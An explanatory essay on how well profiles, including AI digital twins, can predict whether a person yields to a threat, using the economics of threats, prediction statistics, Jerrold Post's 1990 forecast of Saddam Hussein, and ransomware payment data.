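# Psychological profiling and how accurately AI can predict one person's response to a threat

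## What it takes to predict one person's response to a threat

Psychological profiling uses information about a person to predict what they will do. Clinical psychologists do it with tests and case histories, and police forces, lenders, employers and advertisers have their own versions. Much of it is now automated. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European law on personal data, defines profiling in *CHAPTER I General provisions* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, "in particular to analyse or predict" such things as health, reliability, behaviour or movements.

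A profile is a body of information about a person, which might include a personality test, ten years of purchases or the transcript of a long interview. It always leaves out most of what there is to know about them. The question is whether a system with such partial knowledge could reliably predict the person's decisions, especially whether they would yield to a threat.

In a threat, one person demands something and announces a harm that will follow if the target refuses. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) models this as a small game in which the target chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the outcome or punish. Before learning anything about a particular target, a forecaster can start from the base rate, which is the share of people in comparable situations who yield.

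Several of the systems that now make these predictions are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training lets them answer questions in ordinary prose. A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one person and told to answer as that person would. Developers can also fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a particular kind of data, such as records of human choices.

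### How sure a threatener has to be

"Reliably" has no fixed meaning until someone says what a wrong prediction costs. For a threatener the cost is easy to write down. Suppose the threatener gains an amount d if the target yields and loses an amount k if the target refuses, and let p be the probability that the target yields. Making the threat then brings in p × d on average and costs (1 − p) × k. Staying silent brings in nothing and costs nothing. So the threat pays when

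p × d > (1 − p) × k.

Adding p × k to both sides gives p × (k + d) > k, and therefore

p > k / (k + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. With d = 100 and k = 900, it is 900/1000, so the threatener needs to be more than 90% sure that the target will yield. With d = 100 and k = 1, it is 1/101, or just under 1%, so the threatener doesn't need a profile and can threaten everybody and wait for the few who yield.

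In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) derived a condition of the same form for online fraud. Attacking everyone is profitable if the share of people who would fall for the attack is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. If one person in a hundred is a viable victim, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Spam costs almost nothing to send, so spammers send it indiscriminately.

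A great deal therefore depends on k, which varies from threat to threat. Ellsberg pointed out that carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, which makes the threat hard to believe. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on extortion, gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. If she is bound to press it when he refuses, then d, her gain if he pays, is 1,000 and k, her loss if he refuses, is 500, so her break-even probability is one third. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, she would need to be 83% sure that Bob would pay. A companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, which he is certain to press if she presses hers. This raises her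 loss on a refusal from $500 to $2,500 and her break-even probability from 33% to 71%. Criminal penalties for extortion raise k in the same way.

(This treats the threatener as someone who cares only about the average result. A threatener whom a single refusal would ruin will want a larger margin.)

Yielding costs Bob $1,000. Refusing costs him $10,000 if Alice presses the button and nothing if she doesn't, so on money alone he should yield if he thinks the chance of her pressing it is above 10%. That threshold would be 0.1% if she had demanded $10 and 90% if she had demanded $9,000. His response therefore depends on what he believes about Alice. Ellsberg's techniques for making a threat plausible are all ways to influence this belief: the threatener can bind themselves irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. A profile of Bob from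 last year may describe him very well without including anything about what he will believe about Alice.

The formula also treats p as fixed before the threat. But if Bob knows that Alice is predicting him, he has a reason to become someone who refuses, because a threatener who expects a refusal would not make the threat, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes. Decision theorists study the extreme form of this situation, called mechanical blackmail.

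### The average, the ranking and the single decision

People who say that a system "predicts behaviour" may mean one of three things. They may mean that it predicts how a group will respond, for example that 30% of people who receive a certain demand will pay. This takes no knowledge of any individual. They may also mean that it ranks people by how likely they are to pay, placing Anna above Ben, or that it predicts what Anna will do when she receives this particular demand.

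Success at one of these carries over only partly to the others. A system can get the overall share exactly right and still attach the predictions to the wrong people. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the predictions for one question are shuffled among the people. The average and spread stay the same, but each prediction now belongs to someone else. A system can also rank people correctly without predicting any one decision reliably. If Anna yields to such demands six times in ten and Ben four times in ten, it is correct to rank Anna above Ben, but neither is predictable enough for a threatener who needs to be 90% sure that the target will yield.

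### The parts of one answer

The same authors split a person's answer to a question into parts, which shows what each kind of prediction is based on. In an example with invented numbers, a survey asks people to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to pay a ransom for their stolen files. One woman answers 80.

| Part | What it is | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | The average answer to this question | 60 |
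| Person signal | How far she stands above or below other people on average, across all questions | +5 |
| Person-by-item signal | How far she departs from others on this question, beyond the person signal | +12 |
| Noise | What would change if she answered again | +3 |
| Her answer | | 80 |

The item mean is the average answer to the question, so anyone who knows how people in general answer can predict it without knowing anything about her. The person signal is her general tendency to give somewhat higher answers than other people to most questions. The person-by-item signal is what is unusual about her response to ransoms in particular. Perhaps the files are the only photographs of her late father, or her employer once paid a ransom and got everything back. This signal is just as stable as the person signal, but it can't be inferred from her general character, and a profile helps predict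 it only if the profile contains something relevant to ransoms. Ahn and colleagues give an everyday example: compared with most people, someone may like jazz and dislike cilantro. This question-specific part causes most of the difficulty in prediction. Their measurements of how large the parts are appear later, in the discussion of the digital twins whose answers they examined.

The remaining part is noise. Suppose the woman answers the question again a month later and says 71. Her stable answer is 60 + 5 + 12 = 77 both times, so the noise was +3 the first time and is −6 now. Someone who had only her first answer could not have told the 12 from the 3, since both look like a departure from the average that her general tendency does not explain. Separating them takes repeated answers from many people. Noise includes more than carelessness. Ahn and colleagues also count a generous mood that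 raises all her answers by a few points one afternoon, because it does not last.

### The retest ceiling

If part of every answer changes from one occasion to the next, even complete knowledge of a person's stable traits can't fully predict their answers. This limit can be calculated.

If 64% of the variance in people's departures from the item mean on some question is stable and 36% is noise, a flawless predictor of the stable part would account for 64% of the variance and no more. (Variance is the usual measure of spread, in squared units; the 64% is again invented.) This limit is the retest ceiling. Researchers can estimate it without a flawless predictor by having the same people answer twice. The two sets of departures share only the stable part, so the correlation between them equals the stable share, which here would be 0.64. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two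 sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such relation.

A flawless predictor would correlate at 0.8, the square root of 0.64, with a single round of people's answers. People's own earlier answers correlate with that round at only 0.64, because both rounds contain noise. A good enough profile could therefore, in principle, predict people better than their own previous answers do, so a system that merely matches people's consistency with themselves has not necessarily reached the limit.

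The ceiling holds only if the noise is unrelated to the predictions, an assumption that Ahn and colleagues state. This is reasonable for a profile made in advance, but less so for predictions by someone who can watch the target on the day. A threatener who knows that the target has not slept, or has just had a call from a lawyer, has information about the part of the decision that a retest would count as noise. The ceiling therefore limits prediction from stable traits but does not show that the remaining variation is inherently random.

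Researchers also can't measure the ceiling on accuracy for responses to threats in quite this way. They can ask a survey question twice, but someone who has been through one serious threat has learned what happens when they yield or refuse, and so faces the next one in a different position.

### Accuracy and correlation

Researchers score predictions of individuals mainly in two ways. Accuracy measures how close the predictions come to the actual answers. Correlation, computed across people for one question, measures how well the predictions tell people apart.

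Suppose five people answer the ransom question with 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. A predictor that gives 60 for everybody misses by 6 points on average. On a common scale, where accuracy is 100 minus the average miss, it scores 94, even though it uses no information about the individuals. A second predictor gives 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. It gets the order of the five people and the gaps between them exactly right, but each prediction is 30 points too low, so its accuracy is 70. Its correlation with the actual answers is perfect, while the first predictor's correlation can't be calculated because its predictions never vary.

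A predictor can score high accuracy without any information about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, where a predictor that always gives 0 has an accuracy of 0.5. One that always gives the midpoint would have 0.75. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a predictor that has no information about the individual, on the same answers.

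Correlation can mislead in a similar way when it is computed across questions instead of across people. Far more people would hand a robber their wallet than would sign over their house. A predictor that gives everyone the average answer to each question will closely match such differences and get a high correlation, even though it uses no information about the individual. Computing the correlation across people, one question at a time, avoids this problem.

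A threatener also needs more than a good correlation. The predictor that was 30 points too low would still put the most likely payer at the top of the list, but its estimate of the chance that this person pays, which goes into the break-even formula, would be badly wrong.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

Correlations are hard to picture, and there is a standard way to turn one into a rate of correct guesses. Take 200 people who face a yes-or-no choice, of whom 100 yield and 100 refuse, and a profile that predicts "yield" for 100 of them and "refuse" for the rest. Call the number of yielders in the first group a. The other group must then contain 100 − a yielders. For a table with even splits like this one, the correlation r is simply the difference between the two rates:

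r = a/100 − (100 − a)/100 = a/50 − 1.

Solving for a gives a = 50 + 50r. If r = 0.2, 60 of the 100 people in the "yield" group yield and 60 of those in the "refuse" group refuse, so the profile is right about 60% of the time. *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)* (Randolph and Edmondson, 2005) gives the general rule as 0.50 + r/2.

They recommend the display partly because the usual alternative, squaring the correlation, makes useful effects look negligible. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variance, but in the display it corresponds to 60 correct guesses in 100 instead of 50, which is useful to an advertiser with a million customers. That improvement is much less useful to a threatener with one target and a lot to lose. Being right 90% of the time when outcomes are evenly split requires a correlation of 0.8, which only the flawless predictor reached in the invented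 retest example above.

Critics have attacked the rule for assuming the even split. One of them, McGraw, quoted by Randolph and Edmondson, calls the exercise "terribly misleading" because it replaces the real case with an artificial one. The objection is strong when yielding is rare. Suppose only 100 people in 1,000 yield, and a profile with the same correlation of 0.2 flags 100 people as likely yielders. Only 28 of those flagged will yield. Counting both kinds of correct prediction, the profile is right about 856 people. Someone with no profile who predicted "refuse" for everyone would be right about 900.

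Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this point to clinical psychologists, arguing that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rate would by itself. But the number of correct decisions is not quite the right standard for a threatener, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. The profile raises the chance of yielding from 10% for people in general to 28% for those it flags. If a threat needs a 20% chance of yielding to break even, the profile turns a threat that would lose money on average into a profitable one, even though it is "worse than guessing" when judged by the number of correct decisions.

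### How the base rate limits a profile

A better profile might flag 80% of the people who would yield to a threat and only 20% of those who would refuse. If 30 of 100 possible targets would yield and 70 would refuse, it would flag 24 who would yield and 14 who would refuse. A flagged person would therefore have a 24 in 38, or 63%, chance of yielding.

This is Bayes' theorem, in the form Vrieze gives for diagnostic tests in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*. The 80% is the chance that a yielder gets flagged, and the 63% is the chance that someone flagged is a yielder. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues confuse the two. This confusion amounts to ignoring the base rate. Only the second figure is useful to a threatener, and it depends on how many people in the population yield. With the same profile, it would be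 17% where 5% of people yield and 90% where 70% do, even though the profile is no better at telling people apart.

Whether 63% is good enough again depends on the break-even probability. The table shows the total result for a threatener who gains 100 from each target that yields.

| Loss on each refusal | Break-even probability | Threaten all 100 people | Threaten only the 38 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
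| 900 | 90% | −60,000 | −10,200 |
| 100 | 50% | −4,000 | +1,000 |
| 1 | about 1% | +2,930 | +2,386 |

In the middle row, using the profile turns a loss into a profit. In the top row, it only reduces the loss, so the threatener would do better to threaten no one. In the bottom row, using the profile leaves the threatener worse off than threatening everyone, because the six yielders it misses would have brought in far more than the extra refusals would have cost.

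If 30% of targets yield, a profile that catches 80% of the yielders must mistakenly flag fewer than 4% of the refusers for the threat in the top row to be profitable. With a less accurate profile, a threatener can still profit from expensive threats, but only by approaching the few people most likely to yield. In Herley's example, an attacker can score people well enough to rank a random viable victim above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If attacks are so expensive that going after the whole top 1% of prospects would lose money, this attacker does best by attacking only about 5% of the viable victims.

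All this assumes that the threatener knows the base rate and the profile's error rates. Herley's attacker has to learn them from previous attacks, which leads to what Herley calls a Catch-22 when victims are rare. The attacker must pick out victims accurately to make a profit, but has to find many of them before he can learn how. A criminal who sends thousands of demands may overcome this problem. A government that issues an ultimatum to a foreign leader has at most a handful of earlier cases, no two much alike, so its estimate of the base rate will depend heavily on which ones it considers comparable.

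## Saddam Hussein and the ultimatum of January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and annexed it within a week. On 29 November, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 678, an ultimatum that gave Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. After that, other states could use "all necessary means" to make him. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) reports that by the end of 1990 a coalition led by the United States had 676,000 ground troops in the region, against 336,000 Iraqis.

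In December 1990 Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had profiled foreign leaders for the CIA, told a committee of Congress how he expected Saddam to respond. Historians can check his forecast more thoroughly than most such forecasts, because in 2003 American forces captured Iraqi government archives that include recordings of Saddam discussing the crisis with his advisers at the time.

### Profiling at a distance

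People who profile foreign leaders usually can't interview or test them as a clinical psychologist would a patient, so they work from biographies, speeches, past decisions and intelligence reports. *The Limited But Real Power of Power Psychology* (Herrington, 2003), a review of a book that Post edited, traces the American practice to the Second World War. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, prepared an assessment of Hitler that senior Allied leaders read. It was essentially a carefully researched biography with psychological observations, and profiles kept this form for decades. Later researchers added statistics, such as computer counts of the first-person pronouns and qualifying phrases in a leader's speeches. These showed that Bill Clinton qualified his statements more than Saddam did, a finding that did not impress Herrington.

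Post founded and directed the unit that did this work, the Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior, during his 21 years in government, according to the biographical note in *Saddam is Iraq* (Post and Baram, 2002), a later study he wrote with the historian Amatzia Baram. He also led the profiling for the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. He judged that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had a "Nobel Prize complex" and that Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel tended to lose sight of the larger picture in the details. President Carter, who brokered the talks, came to think that such advice had been a key factor in the agreement.

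Carter's satisfaction is weak evidence that the profiles were accurate, since nobody knows how the talks would have gone without them. But profiling does suit negotiation, because Carter spent days with both men and could drop any advice that wasn't working. A government that sets a deadline for war learns whether its profile was right only when the deadline passes.

The CIA also had its own profile of Saddam. In *CIA's Profile of Saddam Hussein*, a report for ABC television four weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Scali (1990) summed up the agency's answer on whether he would back down as "sort of yes and no". The CIA thought him sane and rational but also a stubborn fanatic, and expected him to pause and reconsider his next move. British and French intelligence were reportedly no surer whether he would decide as a fanatic or a pragmatist.

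### Post's forecast

Post was more definite in the statement he submitted to the House Armed Services Committee, published as *explaining saddam* (Post, 1990). He began by rejecting the popular idea that Saddam was a madman. He judged from Saddam's twenty-two years of leadership that he was a "judicious political calculator" who acted only after deliberation and could be extremely patient. If that was right, other governments could influence Saddam by changing what he stood to gain and lose.

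According to Post, Saddam wanted above all to survive in power with his dignity intact. The Soviet official Yevgeny Primakov had suggested that Saddam had a "Masada complex" and would rather die a martyr than yield. (Masada is the fortress where, by the ancient account, besieged Jewish rebels killed themselves to avoid capture by the Romans.) Post rejected this view, pointing to Saddam's record of reversing course when a policy turned against him.

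Post and Baram later detailed this record. In 1975 Saddam gave Iran the eastern side of the Shatt al-Arab, a disputed river on the border, and in return Iran stopped supplying a Kurdish rebellion in which 60,000 people had died in one year. In 1982, with his invasion of Iran failing, he pulled back from some captured territory and offered a ceasefire, which Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, refused. In August 1990 he accepted Iranian terms on the river that he had sworn never to accept. Before the January deadline he released his foreign hostages, once he saw that holding them was uniting his opponents.

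Post saw weaknesses in Saddam's judgment too. Saddam had hardly travelled outside the Arab world, and his advisers were too frightened to contradict him. When his health minister suggested in 1982 that Saddam step down temporarily to get a peace agreement, Saddam thanked the man for his candour, had him arrested and, as Post tells it, sent the body home in pieces. Post thought this isolation had already led Saddam to miscalculate.

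From all this Post drew a conditional forecast. Saddam would leave Kuwait only if he believed two things:

- that he would lose his power and reputation if he stayed, which called for a united coalition visibly willing to use force;
- that he could keep his power and dignity if he left, so the coalition should not insist on total capitulation and humiliation.

Post warned that Saddam might respond with "unrestrained aggression", using any weapon he had, if he felt cornered. Post was optimistic about the first condition. He wrote that "the message almost certainly has been received" about the threat of force, noting that Saddam had stepped up his requests for negotiations after the United States announced it was sending more troops.

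### What could have refuted it

Saddam let the deadline pass. The coalition started bombing Iraq on 17 January and began a ground attack on 24 February. It declared a ceasefire a hundred hours later. Iraq had lost Kuwait, but Saddam was still in power.

Post had never said that Saddam would withdraw, so this did not strictly prove him wrong. But he would have had an explanation for almost any outcome.

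| What Saddam might have done | Explanation available afterwards |
|---|---|
| Withdraw before the deadline | He believed both things |
| Stay and fight with ordinary weapons | He did not believe one of them |
| Stay and use chemical weapons | He felt cornered |

The forecast would be false if Saddam had stayed in Kuwait, as a man with a Masada complex might, even though he was sure that staying would destroy him and leaving would save him. But in January 1991 nobody outside his circle could observe whether he held those beliefs.

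A threatener also can't turn such a forecast into a probability without estimating how likely its conditions are to be met. Suppose that American officials had put the chance that Saddam believed the threat at 80%, and the chance that he thought he could leave with honour at 50%. If the two are independent, the chance that he believed both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Even if Post understood Saddam's character perfectly, and Saddam was certain to leave whenever he believed both things, the officials should have put the chance of his leaving at only 40%. All of the remaining doubt would have been about what Saddam believed that month, which a biography could not settle.

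### Post and Baram look back

Post and Baram returned to the forecast in 2002 and asked why Saddam, whom they considered a pragmatist, had stayed to face such an army. They answer partly that he doubted the threat, and may have mistaken President Bush's warnings for the fierce talk that Arab leaders use without meaning to act on it. They write that even after Secretary of State James Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva in January, Saddam was inclined to think the United States would not attack.

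They also think that the crisis changed him. He had publicly vowed not to yield over Kuwait until the Palestinians had justice, and crowds across the Arab world acclaimed him as the leader he had always wanted to be. He could no longer retreat without disgrace, and he probably doubted that he would keep power if disgraced. The Bush administration made this worse by insisting that there be no "face-saving".

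This is a believable account, but parts of it fit badly with the statement of 1990. Post had reminded Congress that Sadat became a hero for attacking Israel in 1973, even though Egypt lost the war. He meant that Saddam had already won honour by standing up to the West and could withdraw without losing it. In 2002 he and Baram used the same example to explain why Saddam chose to fight, arguing that a leader can win honour by losing to a stronger enemy. If the example supports either decision, it can't have helped much to predict which one Saddam would make.

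The list of reversals has a similar problem. In August 1990, under pressure from the American military build-up, Saddam conceded the Shatt al-Arab river to Iran in order to hold on to Kuwait. As Post and Baram explain, he needed the 500,000 troops he had on the Iranian border. The concession is therefore weak evidence of flexibility.

Within about five months, Saddam gave way over the river and the hostages but refused to give way over Kuwait. Post and Baram point to one difference, which is that he had made his vows about Kuwait with the whole world watching. In the terms of the ransom example, his willingness to reverse course is the person signal, and what was peculiar to Kuwait is the person-by-item signal.

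### What Saddam believed

The captured recordings are evidence of what Saddam thought of the threat. Five days after the invasion, he dismissed air power, telling his colleagues, "Give me one instance when an airplane has settled any situation" (translated by Woods and colleagues). By October he put the chances of war and of long negotiations at 50/50. He also said he had forbidden his intelligence services to send him analysis, because that was his own speciality. In the same meeting, Aziz suggested that Bush would not risk bringing dead soldiers home at Christmas, but might start a war to help his party in the November elections.

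*Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008) follows these discussions to the eve of the war. In November one senior colleague warned Saddam that the Americans might drop nuclear bombs on two or three Iraqi cities. Another, Taha Ramadan, expected the war to be easier than the one with Iran. Aziz thought the Americans would not attack if they learned the fighting would be long, and Saddam agreed that Iraq should show them that it would be. He had his staff prepare the country for a two-month siege.

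In early January Saddam joked about the deadline, recalling that Iran had declared 1987 the decisive year of its war with Iraq and that the year had ended with nothing decided. But at the same meeting he put the army on full alert from the morning of 14 January, and that month he sent some of his largest transport planes to Iran for safety. Woods and colleagues conclude that by then he expected the coalition to attack soon. The evidence for this is better than for what he thought in the autumn, because a leader may talk bravely to frighten or encourage the people in the room but has less reason to send his aircraft to a former enemy.

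So Post and Baram's first explanation is at best half right. Saddam may have hoped that the Americans were bluffing, but he made serious preparations in case they weren't. He seems to have underestimated how much harm they could do. Woods reports that in late December Iraqi military intelligence estimated that the enemy could keep up about 200 combat sorties a day. The coalition flew more than 2,700 sorties of all kinds on the first day, and its air strikes averaged about 1,000 a day for the rest of the war. According to Baram in *Captured Documents* (2010), The Washington Institute's summary of talks on the Iraqi archive, Saddam was confident that his army could fight the Americans to a standstill in Kuwait and get a favourable ceasefire.

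Saddam also doubted that yielding would make him safe, and a threat gives its target a reason to yield only if he expects the threatener to leave him alone afterwards. David Palkki, who helped edit the recordings, said at the same event that Saddam believed the United States had been trying to topple him since the late 1970s.

Bob's 10% threshold in the extortion example assumed that paying would make him safe. Dropping that assumption changes the condition. Let H be the harm that the threatener announces, as the target sees it, and q the chance that it comes if he refuses. Let Y be the value of what he gives up by yielding, and r the chance that the harm comes even if he yields. Refusing costs him q × H on average, and yielding costs him Y + r × H. He therefore yields if

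(q − r) × H > Y.

Suppose Y is 30, H is 100 and q is 0.9. If yielding would make him completely safe, r is 0, the left-hand side is 90, and he yields. If he thinks his enemy would probably attack anyway and puts r at 0.7, the left-hand side is only 20 and he refuses, even though he hardly doubts the threat. If he thinks he can withstand the attack, so that H is only 30, the left-hand side is at most 27 and he again refuses. Saddam seems to have held something like both of these beliefs.

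Post's profile included some of this. He told Congress that Saddam was convinced the United States, Israel and Iran were in league to eliminate him, and he cited this as a sign of a paranoid outlook. He didn't use it in his forecast, although it was a reason to doubt that Saddam would expect to survive a withdrawal. No profile written in Washington could have included the estimate of 200 sorties, which Iraqi officers produced after Post had testified.

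### What the profile got right

A defender of Post could say that the recordings support most of his portrait of Saddam. Saddam calculated constantly, though often from false premises, and his isolation misled him. After the war, his son-in-law Hussein Kamil told him that the troops in Kuwait had become demoralized and that nobody had dared to tell him.

Primakov's alternative has less support. Woods finds no indication that Saddam was willing to martyr himself or his regime for Kuwait, despite what he said in public. Iraq had filled and dispersed thousands of chemical weapons but never used them. Woods thinks the most plausible reason is that the coalition had threatened severe retaliation. If so, Saddam yielded to that threat in January 1991 while defying the same coalition's ultimatum to leave Kuwait.

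In the autumn, according to Woods and colleagues, Saddam also considered setting up a puppet government in Kuwait and withdrawing his troops. In February, after weeks of bombing, he offered to withdraw, and on the eve of the ground attack he was discussing how to do it, though he disliked the idea of rushing out in four days. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who was trying to arrange a peace, wrote to him that other governments thought even a 21-day timetable too slow. This behavior fits Post's description of a man who changes course when events show him that he has miscalculated. Post could also claim some credit for warning that Saddam would try again. In October 1994, according to *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010), a study of the captured documents, Saddam's son told the leaders of the Republican Guard that his father had decided to invade Kuwait again.

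Post had also given advice with his forecast, and the American government followed only half of it. It made the threat of force very visible but refused to offer Saddam a dignified way out. Perhaps he would have left Kuwait if it had. The recordings give some reason to doubt this, because he seems to have expected his enemies to come after him anyway and so may not have valued such an offer much. Still, the outcome does not show that Post's advice was bad.

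Still, someone making a threat needs to know whether the target will yield before the threat has to be carried out. Saddam changed course in February, after the coalition had started the war that the ultimatum was meant to avoid.

### The same life in 2003

In March 2003, with more than 200,000 American troops near Iraq, the forecast was different. The Los Angeles Times' *To Back Down Would Not Fit Hussein's Profile* reported that Saddam never backed down in a crisis. The article retells the biography that Post had used, with the poor village, the missing father and the uncle who told stories of Arab heroes. It adds an abusive stepfather and a vow that Post imagined the boy making, never again to submit to superior force. Post told the paper that Saddam was no martyr, but that to "cut and run" would badly damage his image in history.

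Saddam stayed, and an American-led invasion removed him. Under the conditions Post set out in 1990, it was right to expect this, because the United States now wanted him gone, so he could not comply and stay in power. The newspaper's "never" is harder to defend, because he had reversed himself in 1975, 1982 and 1990. Others now explained why Saddam couldn't retreat by citing the same life story that Post had used to explain why he might. The forecasts differed mainly because the demand had changed.

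Post also thought Saddam would probably use chemical weapons against the invading troops and Israel. Saddam didn't, and Iraq turned out to no longer have a stockpile. Herrington, writing that May, gave the profile a mixed verdict. Herrington thought it should have led readers to expect Saddam to play "a (much) better hand of poker" in his last months, but credited it with a useful warning that he might destroy his own country as he fell. American special forces moved first to secure oil fields and dams, which may have been wise but means nobody can now find out whether Saddam would have blown them up.

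The 1991 war changed Saddam's beliefs about American threats. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* describes how he came to see the war as a victory because he identified Iraq with himself and was still in power. His officers learned to give him figures that matched his views. In January 2003 he told the American public that the United States had been stronger in 1991 than it was now. A profiler who knew only his childhood and his decisions up to 1990 would have missed all of this.

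### How often states yield

A forecaster in 1990 could have set Saddam's life aside and asked how often states give in to such demands. Political scientists call them compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change the status quo and threatens to use force if it doesn't. A deterrent threat warns a state not to do something. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) introduced a dataset of compellent threats because researchers had paid far more attention to deterrence. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later used it to study 210 threats, in work reviewed by the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. They counted a threat as a success if the target complied without the challenger having to use military force. The 1991 ultimatum failed by this definition, although Iraq eventually left Kuwait.

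Targets don't seem more likely to comply when the challenger has nuclear weapons. *Standoffs Nuclear Weapons in Crisis Bargaining* finds that states with nuclear weapons succeed no more often than other states. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) finds that attempts at nuclear compellence succeed 30% of the time. Iraq was threatened mainly with conventional war, so 30% is only a rough guide to the base rate, but someone who knew nothing about Saddam and relied on that figure would have predicted that he would refuse.

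Post's evidence might have raised that 30% figure. Suppose, for illustration, that a record of reversing course like Saddam's is twice as common among leaders who yield as among leaders who refuse. The odds of yielding would then rise from 30 to 70 to 60 to 70, or a probability of 46%, so refusal would still have been slightly more likely.

Any such base rate may be misleading. Targets who would give in to a private demand never receive a public ultimatum, so a dataset of ultimatums leaves out those who yield most easily. Demands also vary greatly in size, and a leader who would give up a strip of border might well fight to keep a whole country and its oil.

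The coalition had good reason to issue an ultimatum even with a low chance of success. A government that would have fought for Kuwait anyway loses little by first offering the other side a chance to leave, so its break-even probability is low. The main drawback was that the ultimatum gave Iraq warning. Woods recounts that Aziz told his colleagues the January deadline left Iraq "plenty of time" to prepare.

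### Chatbots that imitate leaders

CIA analysts can now question a chatbot that imitates the president or prime minister they are studying. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders*, a January 2025 New York Times report carried by The Star, says the agency developed the tool over the previous two years. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, who praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put it into use. No figure for the chatbot's accuracy appears to be public.

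Such a figure would be hard to produce for the decisions that matter most. The agency would have to record the chatbot's predictions as probabilities before each event, then compare them with the base rate and with human analysts' forecasts. It could do this for ordinary decisions, such as votes at the United Nations, because leaders make many of them. But few leaders ever face an ultimatum backed by an army, and success at predicting votes would be little evidence that the chatbot could predict how a leader would respond to one.

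A chatbot version of Saddam in January 1991 could have drawn on every speech he had given, but it is unclear how far to believe those speeches, even leaving aside the possibility that he was deliberately bluffing. Post and Baram warn that his defiant language did not necessarily indicate what he would do. *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions*, however, concludes that before the 2003 war he generally believed what he said in public.

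The analysts would also have had to describe Saddam's situation to the chatbot. He was working from an estimate of 200 coalition sorties a day. If the analysts had instead given the chatbot their own figures for the coalition's air power, it might well have advised withdrawal even if it imitated his reasoning perfectly.

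## Ransomware: who pays when data are held hostage

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some now do this without encrypting anything. Ransomware is probably the most common threat for which researchers have records of many targets' responses. A forecaster in 1990 had few precedents for the ultimatum to Saddam, whereas Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* counted 7,419 ransomware attacks in 2025. The target is usually an organisation, so a few managers decide whether to pay, often with advice from lawyers and an insurer.

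### How many victims pay

Some of the best evidence comes from Dutch police files. *Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) covers 353 attacks that organisations reported between January 2019 and July 2022, and 21% of the victims paid. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues) extends the police data to the end of 2022 and adds cases from an incident response company, which victims hire to restore their systems and sometimes to negotiate. Victims paid in 28% of the 430 attacks with a known outcome. The rate was 21% among victims known only to the police and 52% among the company's clients.

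Later official figures are limited. NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2024* (2025), a yearly summary from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, reports that the payment rate rose from 18% in 2023 to 29% in 2024, but the number of paying victims rose only from 10 to 13. NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025* gives no payment rate.

Commercial sources disagree about how the share of victims who pay has changed. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026) reports a fall from 76% in 2019 to 28% in 2026. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* cites a figure of 23% for the third quarter of 2025 from Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports a new record low in the second quarter of 2026, with only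 15% paying when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. But in the surveys behind Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the share rose from 26% in 2020 to 56% in 2024 and was still 48% in 2026.

Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from which victims they count. In 2019, ThaiCERT's figure for the share of victims who paid was 76%, but only 19% of the Dutch victims paid. That 57-point gap is larger than the fall in ThaiCERT's figures over the next seven years.

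Each dataset leaves out different people:

- Police files may miss victims who pay, since the police advise against it. This would make the rate too low.
- Response firms see victims who can afford them and who often can't recover alone, which probably makes the rate too high.
- Sophos surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees and calculated its rate only for those whose data the attackers had managed to encrypt. This leaves out the 41% of attacks that the victims stopped in time.
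- Gangs' public lists of victims leave out many who paid quietly.
- Australia makes businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or more report any ransom they pay. iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* found at least 75 such reports in eight months, but nobody has to report a refusal, so they don't yield a rate.

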